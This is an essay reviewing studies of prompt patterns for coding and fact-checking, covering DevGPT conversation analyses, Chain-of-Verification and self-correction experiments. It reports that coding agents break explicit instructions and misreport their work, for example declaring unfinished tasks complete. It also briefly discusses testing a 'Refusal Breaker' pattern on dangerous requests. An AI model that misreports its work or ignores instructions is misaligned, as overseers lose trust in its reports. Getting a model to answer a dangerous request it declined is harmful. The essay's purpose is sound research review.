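It is a little unclear what the Cognitive Verifier group tested. Hyun and colleagues treat the pattern as another name for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning without the user answering any questions. But they also say that users must answer the model's questions, and the chat logs suggest that participants did. People using Cognitive Verifier or Alternative Approaches needed an average of 5.4 requests to finish a class, compared with 3.5 for the other two patterns. Hyun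 and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to replying to sub-questions.

The study therefore showed the pattern's drawback clearly but was poorly suited to showing its main benefit. Participants could paste a detailed specification into the conversation, so the model's questions could add little to it. Few-Shot, by contrast, gave the model extra information, because one of its two examples came from the participant's own task. The questions might be much more useful to a developer who has a vague idea and no specification.

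Reflection did better here than in the requirements study, and the two highest scorers both used it. But the prompts were different. Hyun and colleagues told the model to add three considerations that could affect the accuracy of its answer, then update the answer after the user gave feedback on them. In the catalogue's version, the model only has to give an explanation.

The best six participants also all used a paid version of ChatGPT, while half of the 36 participants had the free one, which ran weaker models. The best six spent about 17 minutes generating code and 50 minutes fixing it, and most of them pasted in the tests that their code had failed, which gave the model outside evidence. Ten of the top twelve relied mainly on test code, rather than the specification, when they fixed errors. Participants chose how to work, however, so these habits may partly reflect programming skill.

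### How much one wording can matter

Both experiments used one basic wording of each pattern per task, though Hyun and colleagues let participants add their own context. The patterns could rank differently if another equally faithful wording scored several points higher or lower.

Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, measured how much a prompt's wording affects a model's judgment of whether a text expresses a psychological state. For each state, they wrote several versions of the background, task, definition and coding rules, and combined them at random into 50 prompts. They picked the best and worst prompts on one set of texts and compared them on another. For gratitude, the easiest of the three states, GPT-5.4's F-score was 0.87 with the best prompt and 0.77 with the worst. Adding a persona or a request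 to reason first changed either score by no more than 0.01. On harder states, the best prompt improved agreement with human coders by as much as 65% over the worst. Some of the 50 prompts had far more coding rules than others, so the gap reflects content as well as phrasing.

Alhoshan and colleagues tested narrower changes in phrasing, running 450 experiments in requirements classification with three small models and six wordings, such as "This requirement is about usability", "This requirement belongs to usability" and "Is this requirement about usability?" Plain assertions worked best overall, ahead of questions and of the same assertions preceded by a definition. This may not carry over to ChatGPT, because an assertion suits a small model that mainly continues text, whereas ChatGPT was trained to follow instructions.

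The effect of a prompt can even reverse between two models of the same family, so testing only one can mislead about the other. In *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), models that take images as well as text had to find the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern. Telling the model to act as an expert raised the score of InternVL 8B by 12.7 points, from 44.3% to 57.0%, but lowered the score of the smaller InternVL 2B by 20.3 points, from 38.0% to 17.7%. Tan and colleagues call it the same expert prompt, but their results table lists a structured layout along with it for the larger model only, so the prompts may have differed. The smaller model's score is also below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have written answers that the scoring program could not read.

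*Use of Large Language Models for the Generation of Requirements* (Karalar, 2025) found a smaller difference of this kind among well-known chat models. Structured prompts improved the requirements that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote, while Qwen did well without them.

### What a fair test would need

Testing more questions doesn't solve the problem of wording. Suppose that faithful wordings of one pattern have scores with a standard deviation of σ, and that researchers test k wordings of the pattern and k of the plain prompt. The choice of wordings alone then gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of

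√(2σ² / k)

The gratitude result gives a rough estimate of σ. Fifty draws from a bell curve typically span about 4.5 standard deviations, so the 10-point gap between the best and worst prompts implies that σ is about 2.2 points. With one wording each, the standard error is 3.1 points however many questions the researchers ask, so a real gain of 3 points could not be distinguished from a lucky wording. With ten wordings each, the standard error falls to 1 point.

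The number of questions matters too, and the test needs fewer of them if every prompt gets the same ones. Ronanki and colleagues drew new requirements for each prompt, which added the luck of the draw to every comparison. With shared questions, only those where the pattern changes the outcome count:

gain = (repaired − spoiled) / n
standard error ≈ √(repaired + spoiled) / n

Suppose that on 1,000 questions, a pattern repairs 60 answers the plain prompt got wrong and spoils 30 it got right. The gain is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.9, which is fairly clear. With 250 questions and the same rates, the standard error would be 1.9, so the same gain could be due to chance. Each question also needs several tries.

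Researchers should fix the prompt wordings before they see any results, or choose them using separate questions. Anglin and colleagues split their texts into thirds, one for choosing prompts, one for comparing techniques and one for the final score, so that a prompt chosen for a lucky result wouldn't inflate the final score. The questions should also be new. The PROMISE dataset has been public for years, and Ronanki and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 turbo may have been trained on it.

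Besides the plain prompt, the test needs a second control prompt, about as long as the pattern, that adds a neutral request such as "read the question carefully." Otherwise, any extra sentence could account for a gain. Researchers should also record how often the model followed the pattern's instructions, and count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. Those two counts would have settled most of the doubts about the requirements study. The test should cover several models, including current reasoning models, which may already do some of what a pattern instructs.

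A test of Cognitive Verifier needs someone to answer the model's questions. Each user, or a program simulating one, could get a sheet of facts about the situation and reveal a fact only when the model asks for it. A second group could put the whole sheet into a plain prompt. If that works just as well, the benefit comes from the facts, and the pattern is useful mainly to people who don't know which facts to mention. A third group, in which the model answers its own questions, would show how much breaking up the question helps without new information. All the groups should have the same amount of time, because the programmers in the user study spent some of theirs replying to the model.

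A test of Question Refinement needs a user who can decline the suggested question and a grader who marks every answer against what the user originally wanted to know.

A test of Fact Check List needs answers in which the researchers already know every error. They would first count the errors that appear on the list, then give some readers the answer with the list and others the answer alone. Both groups would have the same time and access to search. The researchers would then compare how many errors each group catches and how many correct statements it rejects. The answers should include code, because White and colleagues reported that ChatGPT refused to make a list for a code sample.

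A test of Refusal Breaker needs questions that a model might decline for different reasons: a missing file, a confusing phrase, a fact that nobody knows, a dangerous request, or a harmless request that sounds dangerous. A single success rate would be misleading, because getting an answer is good when the question was confusingly phrased but bad when the request is dangerous. Researchers should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each kind of question, and check whether the user would accept the reworded question as a substitute for the original.

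## What records of developers' conversations show

Researchers have studied saved conversations to learn how often developers use the patterns in their own work, which experiments with assigned tasks can't show. Several have used the same collection, DevGPT, which Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2023) built and describe in *DevGPT*. In late May 2023, OpenAI began letting users publish a ChatGPT conversation as a link. The researchers gathered such links from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and from Hacker News, a discussion site, at nine points between July and October. The October snapshot has 3,794 different links and 29,778 prompts. About three quarters of the prompts come from links in code files.

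DevGPT contains only conversations that someone chose to publish. A developer who got nothing useful from ChatGPT had little reason to link to the conversation, although some people may have posted one to show a mistake. If failed conversations are missing from the dataset, a pattern that prevents failures will look less useful than it is.

### Marks from other language models

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Chats Decoded*, looked for the catalogue's patterns in DevGPT. Removing duplicates from an August snapshot left them with 7,832 prompts. They used a program to cluster these by topic and studied the 50 largest clusters. They labelled the prompts by hand and used ChatGPT to help check the labels. They then had two other language models, Code Llama 34B and Mistral 7B, score ChatGPT's answers out of 100.

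The results are for families of patterns rather than individual patterns. The Error Identification family consists of Fact Check List and Reflection, and the Prompt Improvement family consists of Question Refinement, Cognitive Verifier, Refusal Breaker and Alternative Approaches.

| Family | Prompts | Average mark from Code Llama | Average mark from Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input Semantics | 56 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
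| Context Control | 67 | 90.1 | 88.4 |
| Output Customization | 271 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Prompt Improvement | 96 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Interaction | 98 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| Error Identification | 138 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| No pattern | 75 | 80.4 | 79.7 |

Prompt Improvement scored about 7 points higher than prompts with no pattern, and Error Identification about 5 points higher. But the labels seem very broad, since only 75 of the 801 prompts had no pattern. Wu and colleagues attribute the low marks for Error Identification to the many prompts that involved "repeatedly fine-tuning ChatGPT's results". That sounds like developers asking ChatGPT to fix its code rather than to list facts, so that category may contain few fact lists, or none.

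The marks are also weak evidence of whether the answers were right. Code was marked on eight structural properties, such as length, frequency of comments and number of possible paths through the program. A login function that accepts every password could do well on all eight. For answers without code, the models judged whether the reply met the request. The averages therefore mix two kinds of mark, and a family could score higher simply because its answers contained more or less code.

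Asking the models to judge correctness directly might not have helped much. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had eight models judge whether functions were correct, and compared the verdicts with test results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Code Llama 34B scored between 0.06 and 0.21 on Java, depending on the prompt, and at most 0.06 on Python. Even GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, approved half of the wrong Java functions. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that such verdicts also vary with the model, the task format and the prompt wording. The averages from Wu and colleagues' two markers never differ by more than 2 points, but both models may have given higher marks for the same tidy appearance.

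### A check for faults in the code

Della Porta, Lambiase and Palomba (2025), in *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?*, instead used SonarQube, a program that scans source code for known kinds of faults. They had GPT-4o mini sort 12,045 prompts from DevGPT by type, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 97% of a sample. Of the 12,045 prompts, 10,034 were zero-shot, meaning they used no few-shot examples, chain-of-thought or persona.

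SonarQube analysed about 7,600 code files from ChatGPT's answers. The number of issues per file did not differ significantly by prompt type for maintainability (p = 0.704), reliability (p = 0.072) or security (p = 0.906). A large p-value alone doesn't show that the prompts were equally good, but prompt type also accounted for at most 0.2% of the variation in how the files ranked.

The security result is the least informative. SonarQube found about 0.002 security issues per file in the zero-shot code and none in the 1,076 files from the other prompt types in the comparison. At the zero-shot rate, those files would have had only about two issues in total, so finding none is no evidence that the other prompts were safer.

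SonarQube doesn't test whether code does what the developer asked, and Della Porta and colleagues leave that question to future research. They also excluded 755 files that failed to compile. Some of these may have been harmless fragments, but others were probably bad answers, and if a prompt type prevented such answers, the results wouldn't show that benefit.

The study did not compare any of the four patterns. Della Porta and colleagues first tried to include a wider set of patterns, but gave up because some were too similar to one another and others too rare in DevGPT. A prompt that asks for a fact list or a better question normally contains no worked examples, so their scheme would usually class it as zero-shot. Any uses of the four patterns are therefore probably counted among the plain prompts.

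This also explains why Wu and colleagues found a pattern in 91% of their prompts while Della Porta and colleagues classed 83% of theirs as zero-shot. The two teams used different definitions, and neither counted any of the four patterns separately. When summarizing the earlier study, Della Porta and colleagues describe Error Identification as "particularly effective", although it had the lowest marks of the six families.

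### How many exchanges a conversation took

DiCuffa, Zambrana and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Prompt Patterns in AI-Assisted Code Generation*, asked which patterns get developers a satisfactory result in the fewest exchanges. They searched DevGPT for keywords associated with seven patterns, none of them among the four. For instance, they used "act as" to identify a persona and "step-by-step" to identify a recipe, in which the user lays out a sequence of steps. They used only conversations linked from GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to code), and treated a closed issue or pull request as a sign of success.

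The patterns' rankings by average number of prompts depended heavily on whether the conversations came from pull requests or issues. Conversations that used the Recipe pattern averaged 7.1 prompts in pull requests, the fewest of any pattern, but 9.4 in issues, the second most. Those that used the Persona pattern averaged 10.7 in pull requests, the second most, but only 2.9 in issues, the fewest.

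Some of this probably comes from counting the same conversations several times. DiCuffa and colleagues analysed 7,976 records from pull requests, but DevGPT's October snapshot has only 1,160 prompts from that source. Each snapshot repeats conversations from earlier ones, and long conversations may carry extra weight as a result. That could also explain why template prompts averaged 147 exchanges in pull requests and only 5.4 in issues.

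Their "effectiveness score" has a more basic flaw. It is half the answer's word count, plus smaller amounts for the answer's length relative to the prompt and for its positive tone. A 200-word answer gets 100 points for length alone, even if it is wrong. A closed issue isn't good evidence of a correct answer either, because the developer may have solved the problem some other way. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) examined 1,012 issues with linked conversations and found that developers used ChatGPT's code to resolve only about 13% of them.

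Mondal, Bappon and Roy (2024), in *Enhancing User Interaction in ChatGPT*, read 85 conversations about Java and Python issues in which the developer had sent more than one prompt, and identified eleven reasons for the extra prompts. The most common was a missing specification, in 34 conversations. One developer asked how to list a project's dependencies and then had to add "How to get them with java". Requests for additional functionality came next, in 33, and 12 conversations lacked background such as the layout of a database table.

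The researchers then tried to merge the prompts into a better first one, and turned 127 prompts into 52 that still produced the original answers. Prompts that supplied missing specifications or context could be merged completely. Requests for additional functionality could be merged only in part, since developers often think of a new feature after seeing the first version. Merging didn't work for follow-ups to erroneous or untrustworthy answers, because the developer could not know about the mistake before reading the answer.

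These results are relevant to both Question Refinement and Cognitive Verifier. But Mondal and colleagues wrote the merged prompts after reading the whole conversation, whereas a model rewording the first message about dependencies would have had to guess that the developer wanted Java. The study is therefore stronger evidence for asking the user questions than for rewording the prompt. It also tested only whether the merged prompt gave the same answer as before, and did not check whether that answer was correct.

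### Newer records, from editors and coding agents

By 2026, researchers also had records from AI assistants built into code editors and from coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. The studies below didn't label uses of the catalogue's patterns, but they show how often people do similar things.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 74,998 messages that developers sent to the editor assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers asked the assistant to evaluate code or its output in 3.99% of messages, and set rules for the assistant's behaviour in 6.14%. Most "from now on" prompts would belong to the second group. The share of sessions with such a rule could be higher, because a developer needs to state it only once. Most of the rules quoted in the study, such as "only analyze; do not modify the code", limit what the assistant may do.

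The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations between general users and Anthropic's model Claude. Users told Claude how to interact with them in 30% of the conversations and visibly checked facts in 8.7%. Both figures cover far more than the four patterns, so the patterns are probably much rarer.

Missing details still cause trouble with agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's action. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of them, and in 44% of those cases the developer had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls endlessly. A clarifying question might have prevented such cases, about 12% of all the episodes. Yet Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-chat*,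 a collection of almost 18,000 agent sessions, that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". Agents therefore don't usually do by default what a Cognitive Verifier prompt tells them to do.

A larger share of the episodes, 38%, involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. Refining the question does not prevent this, and an agent may also ignore a prompt pattern, since a pattern is itself an instruction. In another 23%, the agent misreported its own work, for example by declaring an unfinished task complete. Such an agent could repeat the false claim in a fact list.

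### Why the records can't show what a pattern causes

Developers choose their prompts to suit the problem, and harder problems may draw more elaborate prompts. Suppose a pattern raises the success rate from 85% to 90% on easy problems and from 45% to 50% on hard ones. If developers use plain prompts mostly for easy problems and the pattern mostly for hard ones, the records could look like this:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall success |
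|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80 | 20 | 77% |
| Pattern | 20 | 80 | 58% |

The pattern helps with both kinds of problem but appears to lower success by 19 points. The bias can also make a pattern look more helpful than it is. Developers who know about prompt patterns may be more experienced and describe their problems better, so they would get better answers even without the pattern.

People often ask a model to find errors because its last answer failed, so those conversations were already going badly. This may be why Error Identification ranked last among Wu and colleagues' pattern families. A keyword is also more likely to appear in a long conversation, which could make a pattern seem to cause the length.

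The share of an agent's code that developers keep is an ambiguous measure of its quality. In *SWE-chat*, 65% of the agent's code ended up in the saved project when the agent wrote virtually all the code, compared with 56% when the developer wrote some too. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have been better in the first group, or that those developers may have looked at it less carefully.

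Comparing only problems of similar difficulty would help, but a saved conversation seldom shows how hard the problem was for that developer. Researchers could still take realistic questions from the conversations for a controlled test, and Xiao and colleagues suggest rerunning developers' prompts to see whether the results change.

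## Experiments on models checking their own answers

A fact list comes after the answer, so it can make the answer more accurate only if someone or something checks the items and the model then revises. Researchers have tested this process with self-checks, in which the model judges its claims from memory, and with outside checks, which use evidence from a database, a search or a test run. Fact Check List includes neither. Outside checks have raised accuracy fairly dependably for the errors they could detect, while self-checks have raised it on some tasks and lowered it on others.

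### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known procedure that turns a model's claims into a check is Chain-of-Verification, from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023). It has four steps, which the paper illustrates with a request for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts an answer. The draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
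2. With the request and the draft in view, the model writes questions that would test the claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers those questions: Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model writes a new answer in light of step 3. Clinton and Bloomberg disappear from the list, and Trump stays.

All four steps use the same model, with no search tool. Most of the paper's experiments concern step 3. In the simplest version, the model writes the questions and their answers in one go, with the draft still in its input. Language models tend to repeat text in their input, so a mistake in the draft can reappear as the answer to the question meant to expose it. The "factored" version avoids this by putting each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried adding a step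 in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks contradictions before rewriting the draft.

| Share of items or facts that were right | Plain answer | Draft in view | Draft hidden | Draft hidden, then compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | 17% | 29% | 32% | not tested |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | 12% | 15% | 22% | not tested |
| Biographies | 56% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

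Hiding the draft helped in every row. On the lists of people, an intermediate version that hid the draft but answered all the questions in one prompt did best, with 36%. Someone who wants a chatbot to check a fact list could hide the draft by asking about each item in a new conversation.

The phrasing of the checking question also affects the results. On the Wikipedia lists, open questions scored 22% and yes-or-no questions 19%. Dhuliawala and colleagues also saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim whether it was right or wrong. So "How many bytes of a password does bcrypt use?" is probably a better check than "Is it true that bcrypt uses only the first 72 bytes?"

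The self-check could help because its questions were easier than the original request. To write the list, the model had to think of people who met a condition, but each checking question named a person and asked for one fact. The model answered about 70% of these questions correctly, while only about 17% of the names in the plain lists were right.

Most of the improvement came from deleting items. In the best run on the lists of people, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies written without checking contained 16.6 facts on average, of which about 9.3 were right and 7.3 wrong. The best checked version had about 8.8 right and 3.5 wrong. Deleting doubtful items works well enough for a list of politicians, but a program will not run if its requirements file leaves out a library it needs.

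These results are from 2023 and come from Llama 65B, a model without instruction training that learned the procedure from examples in the prompt. The size of the gains is weak evidence of how much current models would improve. The procedure also used many more model calls than the plain prompt, and some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Perplexity, which uses search, scored lower on the biographies overall but did better on the rarest facts, which a model is least likely to have memorized.

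### Reviews that spoiled right answers

A month later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-checks made models' answers worse. Their prompts are closer to what a person would type into a chatbot. The model answers, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with both the first answer and the review in its context.

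After two rounds of checking its own answers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school maths problems and from 82.0% to 80.0% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point in maths, but its common-sense score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single round. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

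Rewording the request for a self-check didn't stop scores from falling. Llama 2's maths score dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% when asked to "report any serious problems you find", but only to 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. On the common-sense questions, the second, milder wording lowered the score more.

Earlier studies had found that self-correction helped a lot. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the use of the correct answers to decide when to stop. The program ended the review whenever the model's answer was right, so a right answer could never be changed to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose to 89.7% with this method, which can't be used outside a test because the correct answers aren't available.

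Another apparent gain from self-correction came from a weak starting prompt. In a writing task with set requirements, earlier researchers found that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but their review prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A developer who finds that "check your answer against these five requirements" works well could try listing the requirements in the original prompt.

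A self-check should also beat other uses of the same computing time. One round of review takes three calls to the model. On the maths problems, asking an earlier version of GPT-3.5 three times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it suits maths better than code. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by scoring five candidate answers against worked examples with known solutions. The method raised GPT-4o's average over seven tests from 68.4% to 71.5%. The worked examples are a modest form of outside evidence, since people supplied their answers.

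### When a program does the checking

Stechly and colleagues used puzzles to compare self-checking with an outside check. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each type and up to 15 rounds to solve each one. One type was graph colouring, described earlier. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In Blocksworld, it had to plan a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. A disguised version of Blocksworld kept the same logic but used unfamiliar names.

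| Problems solved | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program reports right or wrong | A program filters fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

GPT-4's self-check helped only in ordinary Blocksworld. In graph colouring, its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Most of the proposed colourings were faulty, so a checker that rejected every one would have been right 76% of the time. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

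In the last column, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no mention of its failures, until the program accepted an answer or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts. This worked about as well as reporting each failure. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking many attempts reliably, and rather little from GPT-4 learning from its mistakes. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback hardly matters, but in their own Blocksworld experiment, success rose from 60% to 87% when the program also named the first faulty move. That result would be a reason for programmers to paste in the full error message instead of writing "it doesn't work".

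### Newer models and checkable tasks

By 2026 some models could correct their own answers, contrary to earlier blanket claims that models can't. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models review their answers without outside help. The biggest gains were on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. Correct answers that became wrong after review never made up more than 2.1% of the total.

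SAT solutions, like graph colourings, are easy to check. GPT-4 was bad at checking its own colourings, but these models do well on SAT. In a separate reasoning test, a second look also helped more on the parts where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65, with ease of checking rated by other language models).

The results were different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on the multiple-choice part rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after a second look. The model corrected wrong answers to 15% of the questions, but it also abandoned 63% of the answers it had right, which made up 8.5% of the questions. Accuracy still rose because there were so few right answers to lose. I would not call this useful checking, since a blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time and almost any switching can help when the starting score is that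 low.

In intermediate cases, the two effects nearly cancel. On the multiple-choice part of the reasoning test, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare rechecking with voting or test code writing.

These results suggest asking a model to check technical answers against information given in the prompt. For example, it can check a login design against a stated requirement that administrators must be able to log users out, but it can't determine from the prompt whether a certain version of a library exists.

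### Using the verdict to withhold an answer

A model that is bad at correcting its mistakes might still be able to identify doubtful answers. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, using small open models and multiple-choice questions. After each model chose an answer, Phalod prompted it to say whether the answer was correct and took the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. Phalod then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 on this measure is no better than chance.

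On school science questions, Qwen 7B scored 0.89, compared with 0.56 for a confidence measure based on the average probability of the answer's tokens. If it had answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, 12% of those answers would have been wrong, against 36% with the token measure. On questions built around popular misconceptions, Qwen's score fell to 0.67. TinyLlama scored 0.36 there, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This may be because a misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer also leads it to accept that answer when it checks, though the two tests differ in other ways.

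Even where the self-check helped, a method that takes less computation often did comparably well. Adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, without averaging, needs no second prompt and gave Qwen 7B a score of 0.74 on the misconceptions. Most people using a chatbot don't see these numbers. They see only a sentence such as "Yes, that is correct", and Phalod did not test the reliability of such sentences.

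A small version of DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the experiment with reasoning training, did poorly on both tests. This is weak evidence about reasoning models, because the model had to give its verdict in a single word without working anything out. It also answered only 28% of the science questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) trains models to check an answer before giving it. In the training examples, the model answers a question, separately answers a related checking question, and then answers the original question again. It gives a final answer only if its two answers to the original question agree, and otherwise abstains. Some examples contain wrong answers, so the training skips those passages to avoid teaching the model false facts.

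On trivia questions, this self-check cut the share of wrong answers from Gemma 2 9B from 22% to 10%. The share of right answers fell slightly, from 77.0% to 74.7%, and the model declined the remaining 15%. Training it simply to decline questions it had previously got wrong reduced wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced right answers to 64.3%. The self-check therefore made the model better at choosing which answers to withhold, but added no right answers. A prompt alone is unlikely to achieve the same result, since Altinisik and colleagues changed the model itself and used a larger model to write the checking questions for training.

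Models can also learn from their own verdicts. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had models judge their own solutions to logic puzzles and then trained them to prefer the solutions they had approved. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 31.0% to 44.8% this way, and reached 53.3% when its solutions were judged against the correct answers instead. A model three times the size did almost as well with its own verdicts (52.8%) as with the correct answers (53.6%). The smallest model gained less than a percentage point, apparently because its verdicts contained too many mistakes to learn from. These puzzles, like SAT, contain everything needed to check an answer.

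### A verifier that already had the answer

*Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) doesn't test self-checks, though it seems to strongly support them. It compared several ways of reducing false statements, and "self-verification" did best overall, scoring about 90% on a test of sorting factual claims and about 80% on questions about misconceptions.

The reason is that the checking prompt contained the correct answer from the dataset, along with the question, the model's answer and some retrieved documents. The model only had to notice whether two texts agreed, which is much easier than finding an error. A developer who asks ChatGPT to check its own login code has no correct answer to include, and would have little need for the check if one were available.

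The problem is worse than the stop signal that Huang and colleagues criticised, because the model never saw the correct answer in those earlier studies. The problem also affects what Kumar and colleagues call self-consistency, which normally means taking a vote among several answers. Here, a program compared nine answers with the correct one and recorded a success if most of them were similar enough to it. This measures how often the model was roughly right but does not improve its answer.

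Similarity to the correct answer is also a poor test of truth. The program compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning, so a sentence claiming that bcrypt uses the first 27 bytes of a password would probably score as very similar to the correct one. To test self-checking properly, the researchers would have had to keep the correct answers out of the model's prompts and use them only to mark the final results.

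### Looking the facts up

The most relevant recent experiment for technical answers comes from chemistry. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) gave four models more than 500 prompts and tested both self-checks and look-ups. For the look-ups, a program picked out exact claims, such as a compound's molecular formula, and compared them with public databases. If a claim didn't match, the program gave the model the correct value and had it answer again.

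This reduced the error rate in the models' stated formulas from 22% to 4%. Asking the models to criticise their own answers changed that rate by at most one percentage point. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), self-criticism increased the error rate from 31% to 38%, because it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification without tools did not help either. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the likely reason in a discussion of engineering questions, which is that a model that answers its checking questions from memory may confirm its own mistakes.

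Results varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B's formula error rate fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5's was 1% to begin with. The errors also clustered on obscure compounds. The models made no formula errors on the best-known compounds but got 58% of the formulas wrong on the most recent ones. If software is similar, a look-up matters most for a new or little-used library.

Polat and colleagues break the result down with an equation that, leaving out false alarms, is

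errors after = errors before × (1 − share detected × share repaired)

For formulas, the program detected 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those. The equation therefore predicts 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%, close to the 4% observed. Repair rates were high for every kind of claim, between 80% and 97%. Detection rates varied more, from 19% to 94%, which accounts for most of the difference in how much the look-ups helped.

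For formation energies, the researchers added a detector that flagged a claim when the model gave inconsistent values over several tries. Error detection rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector also flagged many correct values, and without a reference the model often replaced one wrong number with another. A user who finds a mistake on a fact list should therefore give the model the correct fact, not just say that the item is wrong.

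### How many wrong claims a list leaves out

A fact list can expose an error only if the wrong claim is on it. Of these experiments, Polat and colleagues' detection rates come closest to measuring how often wrong claims are listed, though the rates combine finding a claim with judging it. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the look-ups fixed almost none of them because the model had typed them with special subscript characters that the program couldn't read. The program also caught none of the 57 errors in Qwen3-235B's answers on formation energy.

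That program searched for a few known kinds of claim, but language models can extract claims of any kind. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes how to evaluate the extracted claims. Its measures include entailment, which is whether the text supports each claim, and coverage, which is whether the claims include all the checkable content. The text supported 99% of the claims extracted by Claimify, the paper's own method.

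The 99% entailment score measures whether the listed claims follow from the text, not whether the list is complete. A list containing a single accurate item from a page of text would score 100%. Claimify also had the best coverage of the methods compared, but coverage counts true and false claims alike, so a list could include nine tenths of the claims in an answer and still miss the only false one.

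*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which had models extract promises from companies' stock-market filings, describes several ways in which this goes wrong. Models left out some promises altogether, dropped a necessary part of others, and merged separate promises into one. In the login example, a merged item might be "Tokens expire after an hour and the server cancels them at logout". A reader who confirms the expiry time could easily tick off the whole item and miss that nothing in the code cancels the tokens. (The study's "coverage" figure counts valid verdicts on claims, so it doesn't show how many promises the models found.)

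None of these studies measured what share of an answer's wrong claims a model puts on its own fact list, so the 60% used in the earlier arithmetic remains an assumption. Fact Check List may well catch fewer wrong claims than full claim extraction, because the model is told to list only the fundamental facts and has to decide which those are.

### Version numbers and code

White and colleagues' best example for Fact Check List was a requirements file with wrong version numbers. Suppose the file lists a version of FastAPI that doesn't exist. A good fact list would repeat the version number below the file, where the reader might notice it. If the reader asks the model whether the number is right, the model relies on the same memory that produced the number, which can't include versions released after the model was trained.

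Looking up a version number in the Python Package Index, the public register of Python libraries, takes a few seconds. Installing the file in a clean environment checks every line at once and can also reveal that two of the libraries need incompatible versions of a third, which a list of individually correct facts would not show. For version numbers, the list adds little beyond a reminder to do the installation.

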